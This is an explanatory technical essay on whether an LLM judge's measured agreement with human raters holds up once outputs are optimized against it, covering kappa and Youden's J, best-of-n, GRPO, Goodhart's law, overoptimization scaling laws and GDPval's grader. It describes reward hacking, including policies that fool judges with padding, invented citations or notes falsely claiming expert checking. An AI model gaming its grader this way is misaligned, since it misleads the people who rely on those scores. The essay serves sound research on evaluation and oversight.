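# Does an Automated Grader's Agreement with Humans Survive Optimization of the Graded Outputs?

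## How a judge is validated, and what it means to optimize against it

A judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a faithful summary, have no answer key that a simple program could check against. Judges rank models on leaderboards, filter training data and supply the scores used to train new models.

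The case for trusting a judge is nearly always that its verdicts matched those of human raters on some earlier set of outputs. But new models then replace the ones that wrote those outputs, and developers train or select models for higher scores from that judge or a similar one. Whether the judge still agrees with human raters after these changes depends a good deal on what the original comparison measured.

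### How a judge gives a verdict

A pointwise judge reads one output and gives it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt that tells the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before the number. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. A rubric judge decides whether an output meets each criterion on a written list, and the verdicts add up to a score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says rubrics are appealing because every question can have its own criteria, and because the judge makes yes-or-no decisions and so doesn't have to calibrate a numeric scale.

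All of these formats have weaknesses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. The paper's remedy was to count a win only if the same answer won in both orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with rubrics, where judges favor score options at particular places in the list. A reference answer in the prompt can help with factual questions. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 without a reference and 3 times out of 20 with one, even though GPT-4 had written the reference.

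### Measuring agreement

To validate a judge, researchers have humans and the judge grade the same set of outputs (the validation outputs), then compute how often or how closely their grades match. These sets are often small. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), three of the authors graded 100 pieces of generated text, and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts matched human labels 80.9% of the time.

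That figure is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which judge and human give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to misread. Suppose humans and a judge grade 100 outputs, of which the humans consider 90 good:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say good | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Humans say bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The judge agrees with humans on 90 of the 100 outputs (88 good and 2 bad), but it misses eight of the ten bad ones. A judge that passed every output without reading it would also have 90% agreement.

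Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the humans say "good" 90% of the time and the judge passes 96%, so p_e = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868, and κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a numeric scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the table above, α is also about 0.24.

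*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge on responses from five recent models. For one measure, the judge matched the human label on 102 of 105 responses, but kappa was exactly 0 because the judge had labeled every response faithful, missing all three inaccurate ones.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* holds the skill of two raters fixed and varies the share of cases in one category; kappa starts to fall noticeably once that share exceeds about 60%. A low kappa can therefore mean a poor judge or a set of outputs that mostly fall in one category. Reporting the full table of judge and human labels, which takes one line of a paper, shows which is true.

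### Humans as the yardstick

People disagree about which answer is better, so a judge can't be expected to agree perfectly with any one of them. The usual standard is therefore how well humans agree with one another on the same outputs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like if its average kappa falls within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) accepts its judges because, on each of three measures, the judge's kappa with humans falls within the range found between pairs of humans, though on one measure it is at the very bottom of that range.

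The belief that judges meet this standard goes back to the MT-Bench study of 2023. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories and collected answers from six models. They had 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 also agreed 87% of the time with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots.

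These figures leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 66% of first-turn comparisons and humans agreed with each other on 63%, where random guessing would give 33%. The judge still matches the humans, but both rates correspond to a kappa of only about 0.45 to 0.5. Agreement also depended heavily on which models wrote the two answers, rising from 70% when the models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a raw base model, to GPT-4, so many of the match-ups were easy, and 85% is an average over that mix. A developer who uses a judge to choose between several answers from one model is comparing that model with itself, which is the closest match-up possible.

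Results on MT-Bench have not changed much with newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, and found agreement of 79% to 85% on MT-Bench with kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that does not explain it, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78. Most of the difference probably arises because the agreement figure, like the well-known one from 2023, excludes comparisons that humans called ties. Judges have clearly improved where answers are objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of such items, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026.

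Human ratings are the weakest standard for validating a judge where people agree least. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more (α = 0.41) than the people did (α = 0.09), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The lopsidedness problem may again explain part of this, since the human scores were usually within a point of each other. Still, agreement among judges can't substitute for agreement with people.

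### Agreement, ranking and the direction of errors

A judge can assess individual outputs correctly, rank models in the right order, and seldom pass bad outputs or fail good ones. It can also have some of these properties without the others, and a developer cannot tell from a single agreement figure which ones it has.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that a judge can have high overall agreement with humans and still score some models inaccurately. The task was deliberately easy. Nine source models (the models whose outputs are graded) answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges had a list of correct answers to compare against. Humans agreed with the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time, so disagreement among humans cannot explain the judges' errors. Some judges with over 90% agreement gave scores more than 10 points away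 from the human ones. The 90% must be an average across source models, with some of them well below it, because two raters' pass rates on the same outputs cannot differ by more than the share of outputs on which they disagree.

Their score table supports this. Llama-3 70B, the judge closest to humans overall, overrated eight of the nine source models by 1 to 3.5 points and the ninth, the chat version of Llama-2 13B, by 7.5 points.

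Ranking can survive much worse errors than these. Thakur and colleagues also tried a crude program that marks an answer correct if it contains one of the reference answers word for word. The program scored every model at least 10 points too low. But it was too strict with all of them, and its ranking of the nine had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. For a leaderboard that is excellent. For deciding whether a particular answer is right it is poor. (The nine models also differed widely in quality, which makes any ranking easier.)

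Judges tend to err by accepting bad answers. Thakur and colleagues found that most judges lean toward "correct" when uncertain, and that some, notably Llama-2 70B, passed many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 models on checking feedback on buggy programs and found them far better at recognizing correct feedback than at detecting mistakes. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts as good. In the table above, that rate is 80% (8 out of 10), even though agreement is 90%.

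Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the two kinds of error do to a model's score. If a fraction θ of a model's outputs is truly good, the judge passes

θ × (share of good outputs it passes) + (1 − θ) × (false-positive rate).

If a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 48%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 36. The ratio of the measured gap to the true gap, 0.6, equals the share of good outputs passed minus the share of bad outputs passed (the false-positive rate). This difference is called Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J because, unlike percent agreement, it does not depend on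 the proportion of good outputs in the sample. For the judge in the table, J is only 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, despite 90% agreement.

### One judge, many tasks

A judge's good result on one task is also weak evidence of how it will do on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models as judges on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on a set of instruction-following comparisons and 0.72 on the factual consistency of summaries, where the human ceiling was 0.74. On a set about the safety of chatbot conversations, its kappa was −0.24, worse than chance. The human ceiling on that set was only 0.27, and models sometimes refused to answer such prompts, so not all of the failure is bad judgment.

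Two of their results are directly relevant to optimization. The instruction-following set has an adversarial version, with pairs built to mislead a judge. On that version, GPT-4o's agreement with humans fell from 0.84 to 0.58, and that of a smaller model, Mixtral-8x7B, fell from 0.54 to 0.06, although only the outputs had changed. The models also agreed with humans less on machine-written text than on human-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect self-preference, a judge's bias toward text like its own, but the two kinds of text came from different datasets with different tasks, which could also explain the gap.

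### From new models to training on the judge's score

Optimization pressure is any process that makes outputs more likely the higher a judge scores them. It comes in very different strengths.

Optimization pressure is weakest when a developer validates a judge on last year's models and keeps using it on this year's. Nobody used the judge to build the new models, but their outputs may be longer, more polished or wrong in subtler ways. The MT-Bench study gives an early hint of how quickly scores can move. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its GPT-4 score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little data can teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. They added that humans may roughly share this preference, in which case the judge was not wrong.

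A developer can also optimize against a judge by selecting among samples, often called best-of-n. The source model writes n answers to a question, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, which limits how much this method can change the output. Choosing the best of 16 can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, so an answer that the model would almost never write remains rare.

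In prompt tuning, a developer or a program tries many versions of the source model's instructions and keeps the one whose outputs score highest. A phrase that happens to raise the judge's scores then affects every later output, whereas best-of-n has to select again for each output. Optimization pressure increases further when the judge is part of the system, as when one model drafts an answer, a judge criticizes it, and the first model revises until the draft passes. The source model can then address each of the judge's written objections, whether or not they matter to a human reader. If the same judge or a closely related model later grades the finished system, it is grading outputs that were already revised to meet the judge's objections.

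Reinforcement learning on the judge's score is the strongest form of optimization. The model in training, called the policy, writes outputs, a training judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Each round starts from a policy that earlier rounds have changed, so there is no fixed ceiling like the one on best-of-n, and a habit that is rare at first can end up in nearly every output.

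A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the policy generates a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in the standard version, divides by the spread of the scores. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, GRPO pushes the probability of the first up and the last down, and does not push the middle two. Limits on the size of each step, and usually a penalty for moving far from the original model, keep the changes gradual.

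Only score differences within the group affect training. A judge that scores every answer two points too low does no damage, because the group average drops by the same amount. But giving two extra points to answers with a confident tone does a lot of damage, because the algorithm treats those points the same as points for quality. Raising the judge's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure is called reward hacking.

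This ordering is rough, since a long automated search over prompts could apply more pressure than a brief training run. But training against a judge is no longer unusual. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists several projects that use a judge's rubric verdicts as training rewards, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) builds its rewards by comparing two answers criterion by criterion. Xu and colleagues note that rubric judging attracts developers because it lets them train models on tasks where correctness is otherwise hard to verify. Humans often agree least on those tasks, so a judge's validation is least certain there even before optimization.

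### What a validation covers

A validation result depends on the population of outputs as well as on the judge. If the judge from the table keeps the same two error rates but grades a set in which half the outputs are bad, its agreement with humans drops from 90% to 59%.

That sort of change is fairly easy to correct for. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is good or bad, a developer can measure them once and then correct the judge's scores on a new population with a different mix of good and bad outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this strong condition by having the same judge, Mistral Large, grade two models' answers to the same exam questions. On biology, Youden's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, the latter statistically indistinguishable from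 guessing. On math the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Error rates can therefore depend on which model wrote the answer, at least in some subjects, even when neither model was trained to score well with the judge.

Optimization can change both the mix of good and bad outputs and the kind of bad output, because it favors the bad outputs that the judge passes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. How much of the original agreement remains must be measured. Suppose a judge agreed with humans on its validation outputs, and someone then selects outputs, or trains a model to produce them, because the judge scores them highly. The question is whether, on these new outputs, the judge still agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other, and whether its errors are no more one-sided than before.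 Answering it directly takes revalidation, meaning new human ratings of the new outputs. Many experiments instead replace the human raters with a reference judge, a separate and usually stronger model. The reference judge's own agreement with humans was also measured on an earlier set of outputs.

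## Theory: why selection by the judge can undo measured agreement

Optimization can ruin a judge's agreement with humans even if the judge stays the same. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Another 5% of the outputs are bad but share a feature that makes the judge accept them all, such as citations to impressive sources that don't exist. The remaining 45% are bad in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts only one in 18 of those. The judge therefore correctly accepts 47.5% of all outputs and correctly rejects another 42.5%, so its agreement with humans is 90%.

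### Fifty rounds of selection

Now suppose a developer trains on this judge's verdicts in the crudest possible way: sample outputs, throw out the ones the judge rejects, train the model to imitate the rest, and repeat. If the model imitates perfectly, each round multiplies the share of each kind of output by its chance of acceptance and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. After n rounds the good outputs, the always-accepted bad ones and the ordinary bad ones stand in the proportions

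0.5 × 0.95ⁿ : 0.05 : 0.45 × (1/18)ⁿ

| Rounds | Good outputs | Outputs the judge accepts | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 43% | 98% | 41% |

The first two rounds remove nearly all the ordinary bad outputs. After that, almost all that remains is good outputs and the bad ones that the judge always accepts. The good outputs lose 5% of their weight in every round and these bad ones lose none, so the bad ones outweigh the good ones from round 45. A developer who tracked only the judge's acceptance rate would see improvement in every round.

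Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the troublesome 5% instead of all of them. Its agreement on the original outputs barely rises, from 90% to 90.5%. But it now accepts every kind of bad output less often than good outputs, so the good share climbs towards 100%, reaching 92% after 2 rounds, 94% after 10 and 99% after 50.

A judge with much lower agreement can also be safer to use for selection. One that accepts 60% of good outputs and 50% of every kind of bad output has an agreement of 55%, barely above chance. Yet after fifty rounds of selection by that judge, more than 99.9% of outputs are good. Average agreement matters less here than whether the judge accepts some kinds of bad output more often than good ones.

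Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Rate or Fate?*, which treats GRPO as natural selection among kinds of output. In their model, the direction of training depends only on the sign of Youden's J: bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. When J is positive, the judge's errors only slow training, which takes roughly twice as long at J = 0.5.

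The derivation assumes that the judge accepts all bad outputs at the same rate. In the example above it doesn't, and J falls from 0.80 to 0.26 after one round of selection and to just below zero after two. The judge's standards haven't changed, but selection has removed the bad outputs that it was good at catching. Rad and colleagues do allow for error rates that drift during training, and the sign of J at each moment still gives the right direction, but the value measured before training is misleading.

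Selection may undo measured agreement even when bad outputs only tie with good ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The paper's checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so the accepted wrong answers earn the same reward as the correct ones. In the reweighting example, this tie would keep the two in constant proportion. But a neural network can't adjust each kind of output separately, because a change to its weights affects many outputs at once.

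Moya and colleagues prove that two things can then raise the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones. First, a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted wrong answers even more. For instance, if training on correct proofs teaches a model to write more confidently, confident wrong proofs might increase the most. Second, accepted wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so an increase in their share can cause further increases.

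### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Bad outputs can come to score well for several reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure fails under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** A judge's score is partly quality and partly noise, so picking the highest score also picks the luckiest noise. Suppose a judge scores 16 answers from one model, and its noise varies as much as the quality of the answers does. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, while its true quality is only 1.25 above. The other half was luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for this case, which is that the real part of the gain is

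variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

This kind of noise makes the real gains smaller than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest form to correct for, because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly.

In the **extremal** form, optimization can push outputs outside the range in which the judge tracked quality. Suppose the validation outputs ran from 100 to 400 words and the longer ones really were better. A judge that rewards length would agree well with humans on those outputs, and would still reward length when a policy writes 2,000 words. Gao and colleagues use length as their example, and mention that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form harder to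 anticipate because the change in behavior is sharp. Grading the original outputs more carefully would not help if none of them was that long.

**Causal.** A feature can correlate with quality without producing it. Well-informed answers tend to be longer because they have more to say, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed. Padding can mislead the judge even at ordinary lengths. The judge may score a 300-word answer with 100 words of content like the good 300-word answers in the validation set.

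In the **adversarial** form, the policy manipulates the judge, for example by adding a note to its answer that an expert has already checked it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. With a trained policy, this form is hard to distinguish from the others, because reinforcement learning can produce a phrase that fools the judge without any planning by the policy.

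The distinctions matter for choosing a remedy. Running a judge five times and averaging the scores reduces noise that varies from run to run, but it doesn't reduce a bias toward padding, which is present in every run.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far outputs can be optimized against a grader before their quality starts to fall. Their graders were reward models, which are language models trained on preference comparisons to give each output a single score. A prompted judge works differently, but it is also a fixed model used in place of human raters, so the results are a reasonable guide to what might happen when outputs are optimized against one.

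Human ratings would have cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which the paper calls the "gold" scorer. They used it to label the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

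#### Measuring the distance

To compare light and heavy optimization, the paper measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the chance that the optimized policy writes output x and Q(x) is the chance that the original did. In other words, take an output from the new policy, work out how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average over outputs. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies have a KL of 0, and a policy that always gives an answer which the original gave 5% of the time has a KL of log 20, about 3 nats. Since KL behaves like a squared distance, the paper works with its square root, d = √KL.

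For best-of-n, nobody needs to measure the KL, because a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n lands at rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n samples, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

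Best-of-16 therefore has a KL of 1.8 nats, best-of-1,000 has 5.9, and best-of-60,000 has 10. Each doubling of n adds at most 0.7 nats. In these experiments, KL under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

#### The two curves

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Setting the original policy's score to zero, the paper fits it with

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

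reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. The coefficient α describes how much real quality the policy gains per unit of distance before the grader's faults catch up with it, and β describes how quickly further distance eats into the gain. (The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives the d at which quality peaks. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), half the d at which the entire gain is gone. Under reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of the d at which that method's gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well in a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

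Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy's score rises roughly linearly with d, and they interpret the gap between that slope and α as regressional, the part of the apparent gain that was never real. They think β mostly reflects extremal failure, which occurs when outputs leave the range the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, but α was nearly the same for all sizes under reinforcement learning. So a small grader and a large one can look about equally good early in training but differ greatly later. A developer who checks quality only once, after a short run, could easily miss the difference.

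The researchers also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data, and their experiments gave weak evidence for this. Accuracy before optimization is therefore probably of some use for predicting robustness among similar graders trained on the same kind of labels. It is a much riskier guide for comparing judges that may have quite different blind spots, for the reason given in the reweighting example.

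Their formula also suggests that if a developer trains a new reward model on fresh labels k times during a run, the final score rises by β × d × log k, provided that the coefficients stay constant and the distances are additive. The α term doesn't change, so fresh labels help with outputs unlike those the earlier model was trained on, but not with ordinary noise.

#### Whether a model can stand in for the truth

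Since the gold scorer was itself a model, the curves show a small reward model diverging from a larger one whose choices it was trained to copy. The experiment doesn't measure any difference between the gold scorer and real people, as the paper acknowledges. If the gold scorer shares some of the proxies' errors, the true decline could be steeper. Smaller studies with human raters had already found that quality can fall under heavy optimization, so the basic effect doesn't depend on the gold scorer, though the exact curves might.

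*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) later avoided this problem for best-of-n by running the programs and selecting on whether they were correct. When programs were selected by a learned verifier's scores instead, true quality peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, even as the scores kept rising. With selection by execution, quality rose steadily to 0.83.

Other follow-ups also used models as the standard of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, when GPT-4 judges quality. Overoptimization evidently occurs even without an explicit grader, though this evidence relies on GPT-4, which is itself an automated judge.

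*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why the gains grow with √KL. If quality among the original outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K from the original can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect grader. A perfect judge choosing the best of 16 outputs would come close to this limit, gaining 1.77σ out of a possible 1.92σ.

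They also prove that the grader's training data limits the gain. With M preference comparisons, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K reaches about log(pM), moving further from the original policy can only add risk. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only 2.3 nats. The predicted shape closely fitted their experiments (R² of 97% to 99%), which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer.

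### When a KL penalty protects quality

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty for distance from the original policy, so that the policy maximizes its score minus λ × KL. The hope is that the grader will remain reliable if the policy stays near the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked about as well as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

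In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when such a penalty protects true quality. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the grader's error, and find that the answer depends heavily on how often X is extremely large. The error is light-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t), as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

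If errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of an error above t, one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, at a KL of only 0.15 nats. A policy that writes outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, but at a KL of about 0.0003 nats.

A policy can reach an arbitrarily high score at almost no distance by going further into the tail, so no value of λ rules this out. Nearly all its outputs stay the same, and true quality does not change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would produce one.

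The trick stops working when the error is light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining those 10 points takes about 10 nats at either threshold, so the penalty can limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise argue that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

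#### The independence assumption

Independence is the condition that real graders are least likely to meet. Kwa and colleagues give a nice example of how little it takes to break the result. Let quality follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the grader scores outputs perfectly when their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds large random errors to those in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so by one common standard the grader is unbiased. But extremely high scores now come almost entirely from middling outputs with lucky errors, and demanding ever higher scores stops improving quality. (The paper gives the limiting average quality as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling outputs need slightly less luck, but either way it stops growing.)

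#### Judges with a fixed scale

A judge that scores from 1 to 10, or gives only pass or fail, can't make an unlimited error. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, so the heavy-tail theorem isn't the main worry for most judges.

The same may be true of open reward models. The researchers had one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens that would earn unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, despite a KL divergence above 13 nats. They couldn't search every possible string.

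These tests don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, because light-tailed, independent errors should not have produced it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent, and that outputs with large errors tended to have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

Selection can ruin the outputs even when the judge's scale is fixed, as in the reweighting example, where the judge only accepts or rejects. This can happen without the policy moving far from where it started. The KL is 0.6 nats after two rounds, when quality is at its best, and 1.3 after 50 rounds, which is less than for best-of-16. A small KL doesn't guarantee quality when the outputs that fool the judge were fairly common to begin with.

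A strong enough penalty can help with that judge. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales. If the score is the chance of acceptance, λ = 0.2 gives a policy with 88% good outputs, and λ = 0.02 gives one with 45%. But the judge gives higher scores to outputs from the policy with the weaker penalty, so the developer needs another measure of quality to know that the stronger penalty is better.

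### How common the over-accepted outputs are

The theory describes what happens if a judge accepts some bad outputs more readily than good ones. It can't determine how common such outputs are for a real judge, or whether training will produce them.

In the reweighting arithmetic, starting out rare only delays the always-accepted outputs. If they began at one in a billion instead of one in 20, they would still overtake the good ones after about 390 rounds. Real training works from samples, however, and a run that draws 100,000 outputs would almost certainly never draw a one-in-a-billion output, so it could not reward it. The arithmetic also leaves out an opposing effect, which is that training on more common outputs can make a rare one more likely.

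The original validation won't show whether agreement survives optimization either. If 1% of outputs have a flaw that the judge always misses, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a validation set of 100 outputs includes no output with that flaw. If one does appear, it counts as a single disagreement and looks like any other.

Experiments with checkable answers have produced mixed results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a checker. Some of these flaws ruined training even though the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not amplify the natural errors of leaky software tests.

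Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Nearly all the error rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi suspect that these rates understate how often a policy produces errors it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

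Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only data from the training run can detect whether the checker accepts wrong answers. They compare two hypothetical cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the policy, its outputs and every number in the training log have the same distribution.

The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about which answers are correct. Human ratings of a sample of accepted outputs would provide some. A second judge would also provide some to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's, but that difference may be small. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

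## Comparisons across source models

On Fiedler's exam questions, a judge's error rates differed between two source models even though neither had been trained against the judge. Comparisons across more models provide a baseline for the training experiments. If agreement with humans falls five points whenever a judge grades a stronger model, a five-point fall after training against the judge may have little to do with the training.

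### GDPval's grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually realistic test of this kind from OpenAI. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them, producing files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design drawings. Seven models then attempted the same tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's and picked the better one or called a tie. The files were unlabeled, though a model's style sometimes made it recognizable.

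Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the comparisons. The grader is based on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It works on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, except for 12 that it can't grade reliably, for example because they need internet access or software that its environment doesn't run.

Every comparison gets a score of 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. If an expert gives the score H and the grader gives the score A, their agreement is

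1 − |H − A|

A tie therefore counts as half right against either of the other verdicts. The researchers average this over the experts who graded each piece of work, then over all the pieces. They measure agreement between experts the same way, with a second expert's score in place of the grader's.

Suppose two experts prefer the human's work, a third calls a tie, and the grader prefers the human's work. The grader's agreement with the three experts is 1, 1 and 0.5, which averages 83%. The three pairs of experts agree at 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which averages 67%. A grader that reliably matches the majority can therefore exceed the benchmark set by the experts' agreement with one another.

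GDPval's grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, less often than experts agreed with each other (70.8%). Random guessing would get 50% on this measure, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' margin over guessing. The experts' own margin is not large. When OpenAI asked further experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

These are averages, and agreement varied by model. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the least capable models. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favor their own responses.

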